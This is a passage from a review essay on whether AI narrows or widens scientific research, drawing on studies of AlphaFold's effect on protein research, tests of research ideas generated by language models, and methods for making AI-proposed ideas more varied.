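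Lu and colleagues also tracked 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, and found that 53.81% ended in AI. Some attraction toward AI is likely, since only a third of moves would end in each subfield if the three were equal in size, and Lu and colleagues found that AI had a net gain of researchers every year. But the attraction is weaker than 53.81% may suggest, because if two subfields exchanged equal numbers of researchers, half of all moves would end in each.

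To test whether breakthroughs use up ideas, Lu and colleagues treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They counted an idea as active from when it first appeared regularly until it had gone three years without regular use. New ideas surged after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and again after the Transformer, but the surges didn't last. The number of active ideas then fell below the level predicted by a fitted growth curve, and the shortfall was larger after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues see early signs of another decline after large language models but say it is too soon to be sure.

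Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, since a new idea may reuse old words. The study is also about research on AI, so it shows computer scientists crowding into a popular subject rather than AI assistants influencing what they study. Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, a non-AI method of imaging molecules. Successful new techniques may often concentrate attention for a while, whether or not they involve AI.

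### Disagreements that remain

The map example explains why papers that use AI methods can score higher on novelty while covering a narrower range of topics. It can't explain why Kusumegi and colleagues found that language-model users cited less familiar work, while Qian and colleagues found that users proposed more familiar projects. Both studies detected AI use from the wording of abstracts, so the kind of AI is similar. Perhaps assistants help scientists find obscure sources for conventional projects. Researchers could check this by measuring how familiar the references and the topic are in the same documents.

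Timing might also explain the difference. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before models were available that could reason at length or search the literature by themselves. Qian and colleagues' data continue into 2025. None of these studies covers papers from 2026 or isolates the effect of AI agents that choose research questions.

The results on impact are less certain than those on topics because the follow-up periods are short. Qian and colleagues found no increase in highly cited work, but they could follow funded projects for only one or two years, so an increase could still appear. Researchers can study topics without waiting for citations, but this doesn't show whether a new direction turned out to be useful.

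More data of the same kind won't solve the problem of selection. Yan and Ni, and Qian and colleagues, compare authors with themselves, which removes lasting differences in talent and taste but not a scientist's reasons for using AI on one project and not another. The comparison group is also becoming less reliable as more scientists use AI in ways these studies can't detect. A better test would use an AI tool that arrived on a known date and helped with some problems much more than others, regardless of which scientists adopted it.

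## AlphaFold as a natural experiment

In July 2021 Google DeepMind released predicted structures for about 365,000 proteins almost overnight, along with the code for AlphaFold 2, which made them. A year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. Biologists received these predictions whether or not they had chosen to use AI. Researchers can therefore compare proteins instead of comparing scientists who adopted AI with those who didn't.

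The release was also a surprise, so few scientists could have planned their projects around it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Through 2016, the winners' average score rarely passed 40 out of 100. AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, which the judges consider about equal to experimental accuracy.

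A protein's structure is the three-dimensional shape into which its chain of amino acids folds. The shape shows where other molecules can attach, which helps biologists work out what the protein does and chemists design drugs to block it. In 1989, for example, researchers found the structure of an enzyme that HIV needs to replicate, and used it to design drugs that fit into the enzyme. Regulators approved the first of these drugs in 1995. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, and fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have a structure found this way.

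### Proteins with and without earlier structures

Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database whose curators link each protein to important papers about it. About 8% of SwissProt proteins already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out. The predictions added little information about these "solved" proteins but a lot about the others.

The study compares how the number of papers about each group changed between 2017 and 2024, leaving out papers that report structures. In simplified form, the effect is

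effect = (U₁ / U₀) / (S₁ / S₀) − 1

where U and S are the numbers of papers on unsolved and solved proteins, before (0) and after (1) the release. If papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 132 while papers on solved ones rose from 100 to 110, the effect would be 1.32 / 1.10 − 1 = 20%.

The actual increase averaged 16% to 25%, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins, and reached 35% to 40% by 2024. They summarise it as 15% to 40%. The increase appeared in research on what proteins do, how cells produce them, how they interact and how they contribute to disease.

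One of the papers behind these figures came from Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies how sperm and egg cells fuse. The team knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold helped them identify Tmem81, a protein with no experimental structure and no known role in reproduction. They proposed that it joins with two other sperm proteins to recognise Bouncer, then tested this in experiments.

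This shift toward neglected proteins is real but modest. Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one. At either end of that range, a 20% relative rise would increase the unsolved proteins' share of papers by only about four percentage points.

Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug development. Published tests of whether candidate drugs bind to particular proteins did not increase for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. The estimate is imprecise, and companies often keep such tests private. Still, a delay would make sense, because drug developers usually want evidence that a protein matters in a disease before they look for molecules that bind to it, and a predicted shape doesn't provide that evidence. Research on how the unsolved proteins relate to disease has increased, so drug development may follow.

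### What could break the comparison

The design assumes that, without AlphaFold, papers on solved and unsolved proteins would have grown at the same percentage rate. They did from 2017 to 2020, which supports the assumption. But the two groups are very different, and something else could have affected them differently after 2021. For example, biologists might have been running out of easy questions about famous proteins. The paper counts also depend on SwissProt's curators, who could have updated neglected entries sooner because of the new predictions.

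Even if AlphaFold caused the whole difference, the figure could overstate the number of new papers. A scientist who switches from a solved protein to an unsolved one lowers one count and raises the other, so the switch adds to the difference twice.

The average effect falls to between 7% and 17% if a protein also counts as solved when a relative sharing at least 30% of its sequence had a known structure. So some of the original rise was probably in research on proteins that resemble well-known ones.

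Hill and Stein looked at citations to check whether AlphaFold was responsible. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. That fits their explanation, but only about 2% of all the papers cited AlphaFold. If AlphaFold caused the whole 35% rise by prompting extra papers on unsolved proteins, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on those proteins would exist because of it. Either most scientists who benefited didn't cite AlphaFold, which Hill and Stein think is possible, or something else contributed to the rise.

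DeepMind made no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, which allows a further test. Among short proteins without earlier structures, research grew far more on those just long enough to get a prediction than on those that were too short. The estimated relative increase for 2024 ranges from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the test supports the direction of the main result but gives almost no information about its size.

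### Did experimenters move outward too?

Experimenters determine protein structures at nearly the same rate as before AlphaFold, even though it could have put them out of work. Many now use its predictions in their experiments. The most common experimental method is X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays at a crystallised protein and work out its shape from the pattern they make. Starting from the structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement, makes this easier.

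Before AlphaFold, crystallographers had no starting model for proteins without a solved relative, so they used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for these proteins than for others. By early 2024, the gap had fallen below 10 points, and more than half of the molecular-replacement projects on these proteins that reported a starting model used an AlphaFold prediction.

It is less clear whether experimenters now choose less familiar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, think they do. They called a structure novel if no structure of a closely related protein had been deposited more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated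 among proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts with confidence and among papers that cite AlphaFold.

Mohnen and Gans (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold predicts with confidence, then compared changes in experimental work on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. The table shows the estimated effect of going from no usable prediction to a complete one.

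| Type of experimental structure | Change after AlphaFold |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of already-solved proteins | +64% |
| Known proteins in a new shape | +41% |
| First structure in a protein family | −49% |
| A fold unlike any seen before | −62% |

Few proteins have no usable prediction, so these figures exaggerate the typical effect. The difference in further structures between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters of proteins was 21%. Total output can also stay flat, as Hill and Stein found, while work moves from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones.

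First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. A good prediction seemed to encourage them when the protein had a close relative with a solved structure, and discourage them when its closest solved relative was distant. This resembles the gap-filling in Gans's earlier models. But when Mohnen and Gans pretended that AlphaFold had come out in 2016, they still found a decline in first structures of well-predicted proteins, so part of the decline began before the release.

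The disagreement with Sun and colleagues may partly reflect which proteins each study covers. Mohnen and Gans include only proteins that were in SwissProt before 2017, which leaves out many of the more obscure ones. Sun and colleagues cover the whole archive of experimental structures, but they assume that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line, when a falling share has to level off eventually even without AlphaFold. Neither study settles whether AlphaFold led experimenters to study more obscure proteins.

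Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures, and more unusual ones. This supports Sun and colleagues, but the study has the same problem of comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. Google DeepMind also supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

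The evidence is more consistent for scientists who use structures than for those who determine them. Sun and colleagues examined 248,191 papers that drew on structural information. By 2025, the share that dealt with genes lacking an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. Using papers that didn't draw on structures as a comparison group gave almost the same estimate, 5.2 points. Attention to previously neglected human genes also rose, by 29% relative to 2020. These results are in the same direction as Hill and Stein's, though they come from different papers and a different method.

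### When data discourages exploration

AlphaFold seems to have helped biologists explore by giving them more information. Hoelzemann and colleagues show that information can also discourage exploration if it reveals one option that is good but not the best.

In their model, several people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. Everyone chooses twice, and after the first round they all learn the value of every project that anyone tried. Several people can choose the same project, and each gets its full value.

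In one of their examples, five people face five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an untried project is worth 3.6 on average. If nobody knows at the start what any project is worth, the five people each try a different one, and they have a 67% chance of finding at least one worth 15. In the second round, they all choose the best project found. On average, each person earns about 14.6 over the two rounds.

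Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. A person who chooses it twice earns 12 for certain. If she tries an unknown project first, she can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, when she can still fall back on the known project, for a total of 11.4. Everyone therefore chooses the known project, and nobody finds a project worth 15.

The information does harm only because people choose separately. If four of them agreed to try the other four projects, each explorer could expect about 14.9, and the person who stayed with the safe project would do even better. But each explorer takes the whole loss from a bad choice and shares the gain from a good one with everyone else.

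Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model with 180 participants, who searched for gems hidden in five mountains. They played in groups of five and could not talk to each other. Showing them the location of a medium-value ruby reduced the share of mountains with hidden contents that they explored by 38.6 percentage points. It also made them 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one, and lowered group earnings by about 5%. Showing them a low-value topaz had no clear effect, and showing them a diamond helped.

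The effect weakened when only three players could profit from the same mountain and disappeared when only one could. Competition therefore encouraged exploration by making the known option less valuable. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, by contrast, competition can push firms toward familiar ideas.

Hoelzemann and colleagues drew evidence from real searches for genes that cause diseases. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol. Much of the later work followed that lead, and scientists didn't identify the real cause, the gene ABCA1, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

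Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads. Hoelzemann and colleagues' main estimates are a 16-percentage-point lower chance of a breakthrough and a delay of 2.8 years. Their simplest comparison gives 11 percentage points and 1.7 years.

Diseases with moderate leads might be harder to explain. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a version of it, because mouse experiments are cheaper. If many of these genes are moderately linked to a disease, scientists are more likely to find a moderate lead early. This analysis also found fewer breakthroughs and longer delays. Diseases with many moderately linked genes may still have no single strong cause to find, but the delay also appeared when the researchers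 looked only at diseases for which scientists eventually found a strong link.

### Which kind of tool is AlphaFold?

From the revealed ruby and the early gene leads, people learned that one particular option was fairly good. AlphaFold instead gave biologists the same kind of information about nearly every protein, without indicating which was most worth studying. Hill and Stein call this a "floodlight" effect. A chat assistant that recommended the same promising gene to every biologist would be more like the ruby.

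Sun and colleagues make a related distinction based on where a tool improves the chance of success most. Suppose a familiar project succeeds 60% of the time and a distant one 10% of the time. Ignoring costs, a scientist should choose the distant project only if success there is worth more than six times as much. If a tool raises the chances to 90% and 30%, that threshold falls to three times. If it raises only the familiar project's chance to 90%, the threshold rises to nine times. Sun and colleagues class AlphaFold with the first kind of tool. They class traditional molecular replacement, which needs the known structure of a related protein, with the second.

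AlphaFold also learned from existing structures, so training on well-studied examples doesn't by itself make a tool narrow science. The effect depends on whether the tool's predictions are also accurate for less-studied cases. AlphaFold relies heavily on comparing a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms, and cheap DNA sequencing has provided these for many proteins that nobody has studied closely. Hill and Stein found that its average confidence score was nearly the same for proteins with and without solved structures. Its predictions are worse for proteins with few known relatives, so it has helped much less with some neglected proteins than with others.

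This is good evidence that AI can widen research, but AlphaFold had unusual advantages. Its developers had a precisely defined problem, an open archive that structural biologists had been filling since the 1970s, and a regular contest to check the answers. They then released the predictions for free. Many fields have no such archive, so tools that depend on one will arrive there late, if at all. Hao and colleagues could therefore be right that data availability explains narrowing across science as a whole, even if AlphaFold widened research on proteins.

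If biologists had moved to proteins from questions that a protein's structure doesn't help to answer, research on proteins could look broader while biology as a whole became narrower. The protein studies can't rule this out, because they mostly compare some proteins or genes with others. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that their own study can't exclude such a streetlight effect.

The effect could also change as new AI models learn from the experiments that AlphaFold encouraged. If Mohnen and Gans are right, those models will have more examples of known proteins changing shape or binding to other molecules, but fewer of entirely new folds. They could become better at answering detailed questions about familiar proteins without improving much on the most unusual ones.

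## Tests of research ideas proposed by AI

AlphaFold helps with problems that biologists have already chosen. Language models can also suggest the problem, and researchers have tested this by comparing the models' ideas with human work. In these tests the experimenters decide which ideas come from AI, so the results don't depend on which scientists chose to use it. The drawback is that people have carried out very few of the ideas.

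### Novel ideas that repeat each other

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of research ideas from AI and from human experts. They paid 49 specialists in language processing to write one project proposal each, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style. Then 79 specialists rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones the AI had written. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance.

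The comparison somewhat favored the AI. Of the 49 specialists, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest.

Those 4,000 ideas were also very repetitive. Si and colleagues gave the agent the titles of its earlier ideas and told it to avoid repeating them, but only about 200 ideas per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates. If 1,000 scientists each received one of those 200 ideas at random, each idea would go to about five of them.

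In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. The researchers each received a human or AI idea at random and spent 103 hours on it on average. New reviewers rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
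|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. Their novelty scores fell even though the researchers were not allowed to change an idea's central method. The second group of reviewers had a full paper and code to examine, so they probably found some of the AI proposals less novel than they had first seemed.

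Both studies used a model from 2024 and covered only new ways of prompting language models. The ratings are weak evidence about current systems, but later studies have found the same lack of variety in newer models and in many other fields.

### What agents propose after reading five papers

Tang and Yang carried out the largest test of variety. They selected 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power, in 12 fields and drew 11,520 sets of five related papers from them. For each set, they gave an AI research agent the titles and abstracts of the five "seed" papers and asked it to propose a project.

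Tang and Yang compared five frameworks, meaning procedures for getting an idea out of a language model:

- Zero-shot: the model answers once and can't search for other papers.
- AI Scientist: the model criticises and revises its idea over five rounds.
- ResearchAgent: the model chooses a problem, then a method, then an experiment, and other agents score each stage.
- Agent Laboratory: two copies of the model, playing a postdoc and a PhD student, discuss a plan.
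- Co-Scientist: competing hypotheses go through a tournament, and the model improves the winners.

The last four frameworks could search for more papers, but only those available when the seed papers came out. All five called for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's prompt called for an idea "unlike anything seen before". Tang and Yang ran each framework with five language models. Of the 232,800 runs, 219,655 produced a usable idea.

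Tang and Yang then turned the research question and method of every idea and every human paper into embeddings. Their first measure, breadth, is the average cosine distance between ideas in the same research area. The second is an idea's distance from the average position of its five seed papers. For the third, they took the most common 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year and counted how many appeared anywhere in the AI ideas.

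| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Which human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 | The seed papers |
| Distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers that cite a seed paper |
| Next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers that cite a seed paper |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers and stayed about 21% closer to the seed papers. They were less spread out in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were slightly more spread out, by 0.008, though this could be chance. Even in mathematics, they stayed closer to the seed papers and covered fewer of the next year's keywords than the human papers did.

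Agent Laboratory's ideas were almost as far from the seed papers as human work was (0.382), but they had the lowest breadth of any framework (0.541). This may be because its agents are prompted to specify which machine-learning models and datasets to use, whatever the field. Adding a machine-learning model to a plan for studying how egg cells mature moves the plan away from the seed papers, but also closer to every other plan that includes one.

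Using several models made the ideas only a little more varied. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap between a typical set of AI ideas and the human papers. Different models therefore seem to propose similar ideas.

The agents changed methods much more often than questions. Only 10.5% of ideas had a research question that was absent from the five seed papers, while 90.4% had a new method. For example, in one set of seed papers about machine learning on networks, one paper used random walks (paths that hop at random from point to point) and another used polynomial functions. All five frameworks proposed new ways of using at least one of these techniques, with names such as PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR and PolyDiff-GNN.

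*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found a similar preference by sorting ideas according to their motivation and method. Language models mostly proposed bridging separate lines of work and synthesising existing methods, while human papers were spread more evenly over other motivations and methods. A model could therefore score well on recombinant novelty by repeatedly combining existing work, yet still offer mostly one kind of project.

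### Are human papers a fair comparison?

Four of the five language models in Tang and Yang's test were small, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all with seed papers from 2022. Its ideas were narrower than those of the small models and also narrower than the matching human papers, with a breadth of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the papers. This is some evidence that the narrowness doesn't come from using weak models. But the result covers only one model and one year of papers, and it doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

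The five seed papers are a bigger problem. A scientist choosing her next project has read hundreds of papers, talked to colleagues and watched some of her own experiments fail. Most of the agents could search for more papers, but they still started from five abstracts on one topic. Each paper also has peculiarities, such as an unusual material or a local dataset, and an idea based on what the five have in common will lose most of them. Ideas produced this way will probably be more alike than the papers are, even if a person writes them.

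The human papers had also been through a selection that the AI ideas had not. The researchers had carried out the work, changed course when something failed, and got the result published. Their initial proposals might have been more similar to one another than the finished papers were, or less similar. Some of the later papers probably cite a seed paper for a minor reason, such as a statistical method, which would make human research seem to have moved further from its starting point than it had.

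The keyword measure doesn't capture how valuable an idea is. An agent that proposed only important questions that everyone else had overlooked would cover almost none of the next year's most popular keywords, so a low score could be a sign that an agent is widening science. Here it probably isn't, because the ideas were also close to the seed papers, but the score alone can't show how close they were.

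Tang and Yang also estimated the likely impact of each idea from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. The AI ideas scored about 21% lower than later human work on this estimate, although GPT-5.4's ideas scored about the same as the human work. The estimate is weak, since its predictions for real papers had a correlation of only about 0.16 with their actual citations.

The results for breadth and distance are harder to dismiss because they hold for every framework and every model. They show that agents given a short reading list mostly elaborate on it, even when told to be original. To find out whether people would do better, researchers could give scientists the same five abstracts and ask each for a proposal.

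### Hypotheses that models rarely propose

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (also titled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*), Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared hypotheses that scientists and language models proposed for the same research puzzles. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to separate the puzzle behind each paper from the hypotheses its authors had proposed. They then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and its background and asked for hypotheses.

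The nineteen models that answered without extended reasoning proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, even when the models came from different companies. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, proposed a wider range, and the number of parameters didn't fully explain the difference. Hypotheses may therefore become somewhat more varied as reasoning becomes standard, but GPT-5.4's narrow results in Tang and Yang's test make this uncertain.

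Bao and colleagues could not establish whether reasoning models were more or less varied than human scientists, despite the study's title. The "contemporary AI" in the study consists of 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

The finding is clearer for null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect or relationship, for example that a popular supplement does not affect memory. Human authors rarely proposed them, but all 26 models proposed them even less often, including two "deep research" agents that could search the web for an established belief worth challenging.

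Bao and colleagues suggest that journals publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data. This is plausible, and it would mean that models exaggerate a bias scientists already have. But the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors knew how their experiments had turned out. Some of them may have adopted a null hypothesis only after finding no effect. The models were also free to choose any kind of hypothesis, so the result shows what they propose by default, and a scientist who wants null hypotheses can ask for them.

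If many scientists rely on the default, some questions could go unasked. For example, an assistant that keeps suggesting new effects of a popular gene, but never that a well-known effect might not be real, would lead scientists to extend a literature that may be partly wrong.

Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling for years, perhaps because of efforts to make research more open and replicable. It rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more so in medicine, where AI use is more common.

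The timing suggests a link but can't establish one, because the analysis doesn't compare authors who used ChatGPT with authors who didn't. Much of the research published in 2023 began before ChatGPT existed, so an early rise would reflect how people wrote their abstracts more than which hypotheses they tested. For example, a chatbot shortening an abstract might drop the sentence about a treatment that made no difference. Medical research also shifted heavily toward one topic during the pandemic and then away from it, which could explain some of the contraction in medical topics that Bao and colleagues attribute to language models.

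### Which ideas scientists would take up

Even a varied list of ideas won't widen the directions science explores if scientists only pick the safest ones. Bao and colleagues therefore sent scientists five AI-generated hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper, chosen to differ from one another. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt the idea.

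The scientists cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true. When one idea scored a point higher than another for probability, the same scientist's willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher on average. An extra point for novelty added only 0.12, so an idea one point less probable would need to be about 2.6 points more novel to be equally attractive. Researchers in biology and medicine put more weight on probability than social scientists did, which Bao and colleagues think reflects the high cost of failed experiments.

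Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even after accounting for their ratings of quality. Raising the cosine similarity between an AI idea and a scientist's own hypotheses by 0.2 added about as much to willingness as two extra points of novelty. This may reflect practicality rather than vanity, since scientists already have the skills and equipment for projects like their own. Either way, an assistant that learned from such choices would offer more ideas close to each user's existing work.

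In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, by contrast, reviewers' overall scores for proposals correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). These reviewers came from a different field, but the task may explain more of the contrast. They were judging proposals that other people would have to carry out, while Bao and colleagues asked scientists what they would be willing to pursue themselves. High novelty ratings in a blind review may therefore be a poor guide to what scientists will work on.

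AI judges can't easily replace these ratings. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the same hypotheses, and no model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any measure. The models rated nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale. Bao and colleagues then trained a model on the scientists' ratings, and it did better. In biology, it identified the more novel of two ideas 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But training an agent to score well with such a judge could pass on the scientists' preferences, including their caution.

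### Searching where few scientists are

Some researchers have designed systems to look for ideas that scientists are likely to miss. They often cite a discovery by the information scientist Swanson. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which reduces blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood. A separate group showed that fish oil makes blood less thick. Hardly anyone read both groups of papers, so nobody had suggested treating the disorder with fish oil until Swanson did, and experiments later supported the idea.

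Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, automated this kind of search. Their network contains materials, their useful properties, and the scientists who have published on each. If the path from a property to a material is long, few people are in a position to think of connecting them. A second measure estimates whether the connection is plausible, based on how similarly papers use the two terms.

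A setting called β, which runs from −1 to 1, controls how the system combines the two measures. At 0 it considers only plausibility. Negative values favour ideas that scientists could easily reach, and positive values favour ideas they probably couldn't. At 1 the system picks the most remote materials, regardless of plausibility.

For most of the tests, Sourati and Evans used only papers published before 2001 and generated 50 candidates at each value of β. As β rose, scientists later discovered fewer of the candidates and usually took longer to discover the ones they did. This was intended, but it means later publications can't show whether the undiscovered candidates were any good. So Sourati and Evans evaluated the candidates with theoretical calculations of how well each should work, such as simulations of how much electrical power a material could generate from heat.

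The candidates' scores for theoretical plausibility held up under moderate avoidance of the crowd, but collapsed once β reached about 0.4. The best range for β was usually 0.2 to 0.3, where candidates scientists were unlikely to propose still scored well. For some properties, the candidates scored higher than scientists' published discoveries.

These are good results, but they are calculations, not experiments, and were available for fewer than half of the properties. Scientists may also avoid a material for reasons that neither measure includes, such as it being toxic, expensive or hard to make.

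Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, applied the same approach to research on language models. They broke 16,068 papers into 273 recurring building blocks, most of them methods or techniques, and considered all 3.35 million ways of combining three. One model estimates how coherent a combination is, based on which blocks appear together in papers. Another estimates how "available" it is, based on whether a group of existing authors has the background to think of it. The score is

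F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

with both terms measured in standard deviations from the average, and β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.7, a combination that is 1 standard deviation above average for coherence and 2 above for unavailability scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. If the two values were swapped, it would score 1.3.

Artiles and colleagues compared the 300 highest-scoring combinations with 300 chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 and 300 chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro from the same list of blocks. They measured each set's variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct ideas and ranges from 1 if all 300 are identical to 300 if none overlap.

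| Source of the 300 ideas | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Claude, separate requests | 56.5 |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97.4 |
| Gemini, one long list | 182.7 |
| Claude, one long list | 197.9 |
| System that avoids available ideas | 225.2 |
| Random combinations | 250.4 |

The new system produced the most varied ideas of any method except random choice. But Claude achieved about 84% of the same improvement in variety by writing all 300 ideas in one list, where it had access to its earlier suggestions. Much of the repetition may therefore come from asking a model the same question many times in separate conversations, as thousands of scientists do when they each use their own chatbot.

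Any loss in quality was too small to show up in the human ratings. Claude turned every combination into a short proposal, and ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the system's ideas and Claude's own the same average score, 4.03. Claude's ideas scored highest for coherence and promise, while the system's scored highest for novelty and feasibility. None of these results is very reliable, because each method had only ten ideas, each rated once. Random combinations scored 3.75, better than Gemini's ideas at 3.68, which may mean that Claude can make almost any combination sound sensible. Nobody rated the ideas from the long lists separately.

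Another test used only papers from before 2025 to predict which combinations would appear in 2025. When the system ranked combinations by coherence alone, its top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared, 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 had not appeared in any earlier paper. At β = 0.4, the total fell to 453 but the number of new combinations rose to 40. At 0.6 the system found only 31 in total, not much better than chance, and at 0.9 it found none. The 300 ideas were generated at β = 0.7, above the range where this test offers much support. But ideas that nobody is placed to think of should rarely appear in the next year's papers, so a longer follow-up would be more informative.

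Artiles and colleagues also had an AI research agent carry out ten ideas from each source. Two of Claude's ten ideas were initially about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. After the agent had refined the ideas, run experiments and written reports, eight of the ten were about interpretability. None of the avoiding system's ideas shifted toward it. A varied list of ideas can evidently become less varied during the research, which tests of the ideas alone would not detect.

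Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools, which is a further reason for caution. The system also can't distinguish an idea that people have overlooked from one they avoid because it is dangerous, so Artiles and colleagues advise against using it in fields such as those with military applications without a separate safety analysis.

### Prompting for variety

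Other methods change only how people question the model. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, ask it to find a problem with the same structure in another field and borrow a solution. For example, an implant that releases a cancer drug into tissue resembles an underground tank that leaks chemicals into soil, because in both cases a substance spreads from a fixed source through uneven material. The analogy led the model to software that environmental engineers use to predict how pollution moves through groundwater.

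Shen and colleagues tested analogies on 50 research problems with three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Without analogies, 150 solutions to a problem amounted to about 6 distinct ones by the Vendi score, a measure of diversity. Asking for solutions from other fields raised this to about 8, and using analogies raised it to about 16. An AI judge rated 2% to 9% of solutions as novel without analogies, depending on the model, and 50% to 69% with them.

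Human judges considered the analogy-based solutions a reasonable approach 67% of the time, so a scientist would have to discard about a third of them. That seems acceptable when ideas are easy to check, but it would be a serious drawback if each check took months of laboratory work. Shen and colleagues also implemented solutions for four biomedical problems, and these matched or beat established methods on several measures. These results show that some analogies work, but they don't establish what proportion would. The method starts from a given research problem, so it widens the choice of solutions but not of questions.

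Ulrich (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, studied ideas for consumer products that college students might buy for under $50. The AI ideas appealed more to buyers than human ideas did but were less varied. Several simpler methods raised their variety almost to the human level, including pooling ideas from different companies' models and telling the model to answer as different kinds of people. Newer models also produced more varied ideas than older ones. Matching human variety may be harder in science, since pooling models closed only about a third of the gap with people in Tang and Yang's test.

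When models answer separately and their ideas are pooled, each idea is at least independent of the other models' answers. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that proposals agents develop together are not independent samples, because each one depends on the group's earlier discussion. Five agents that discuss a problem before answering could therefore produce less variety than five that answer separately.

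Most of these methods are easy to use, but a scientist who wants one good idea has little reason to ask for 300 varied ones or to check whether her colleagues received the same suggestion. Variety mainly benefits the field as a whole, so universities, funders or the companies that build the assistants may have to make it the default.

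## What scientists ask AI to do

AI's ideas can only redirect science if scientists ask for them. In late 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use their AI models. All three sell these models and benefit if the models look useful, but they also have records of scientists' requests that outside researchers can't normally see. In OpenAI's data, only a small share of requests are for ideas, and scientists usually bring a question or idea of their own.

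### Mostly reading and writing

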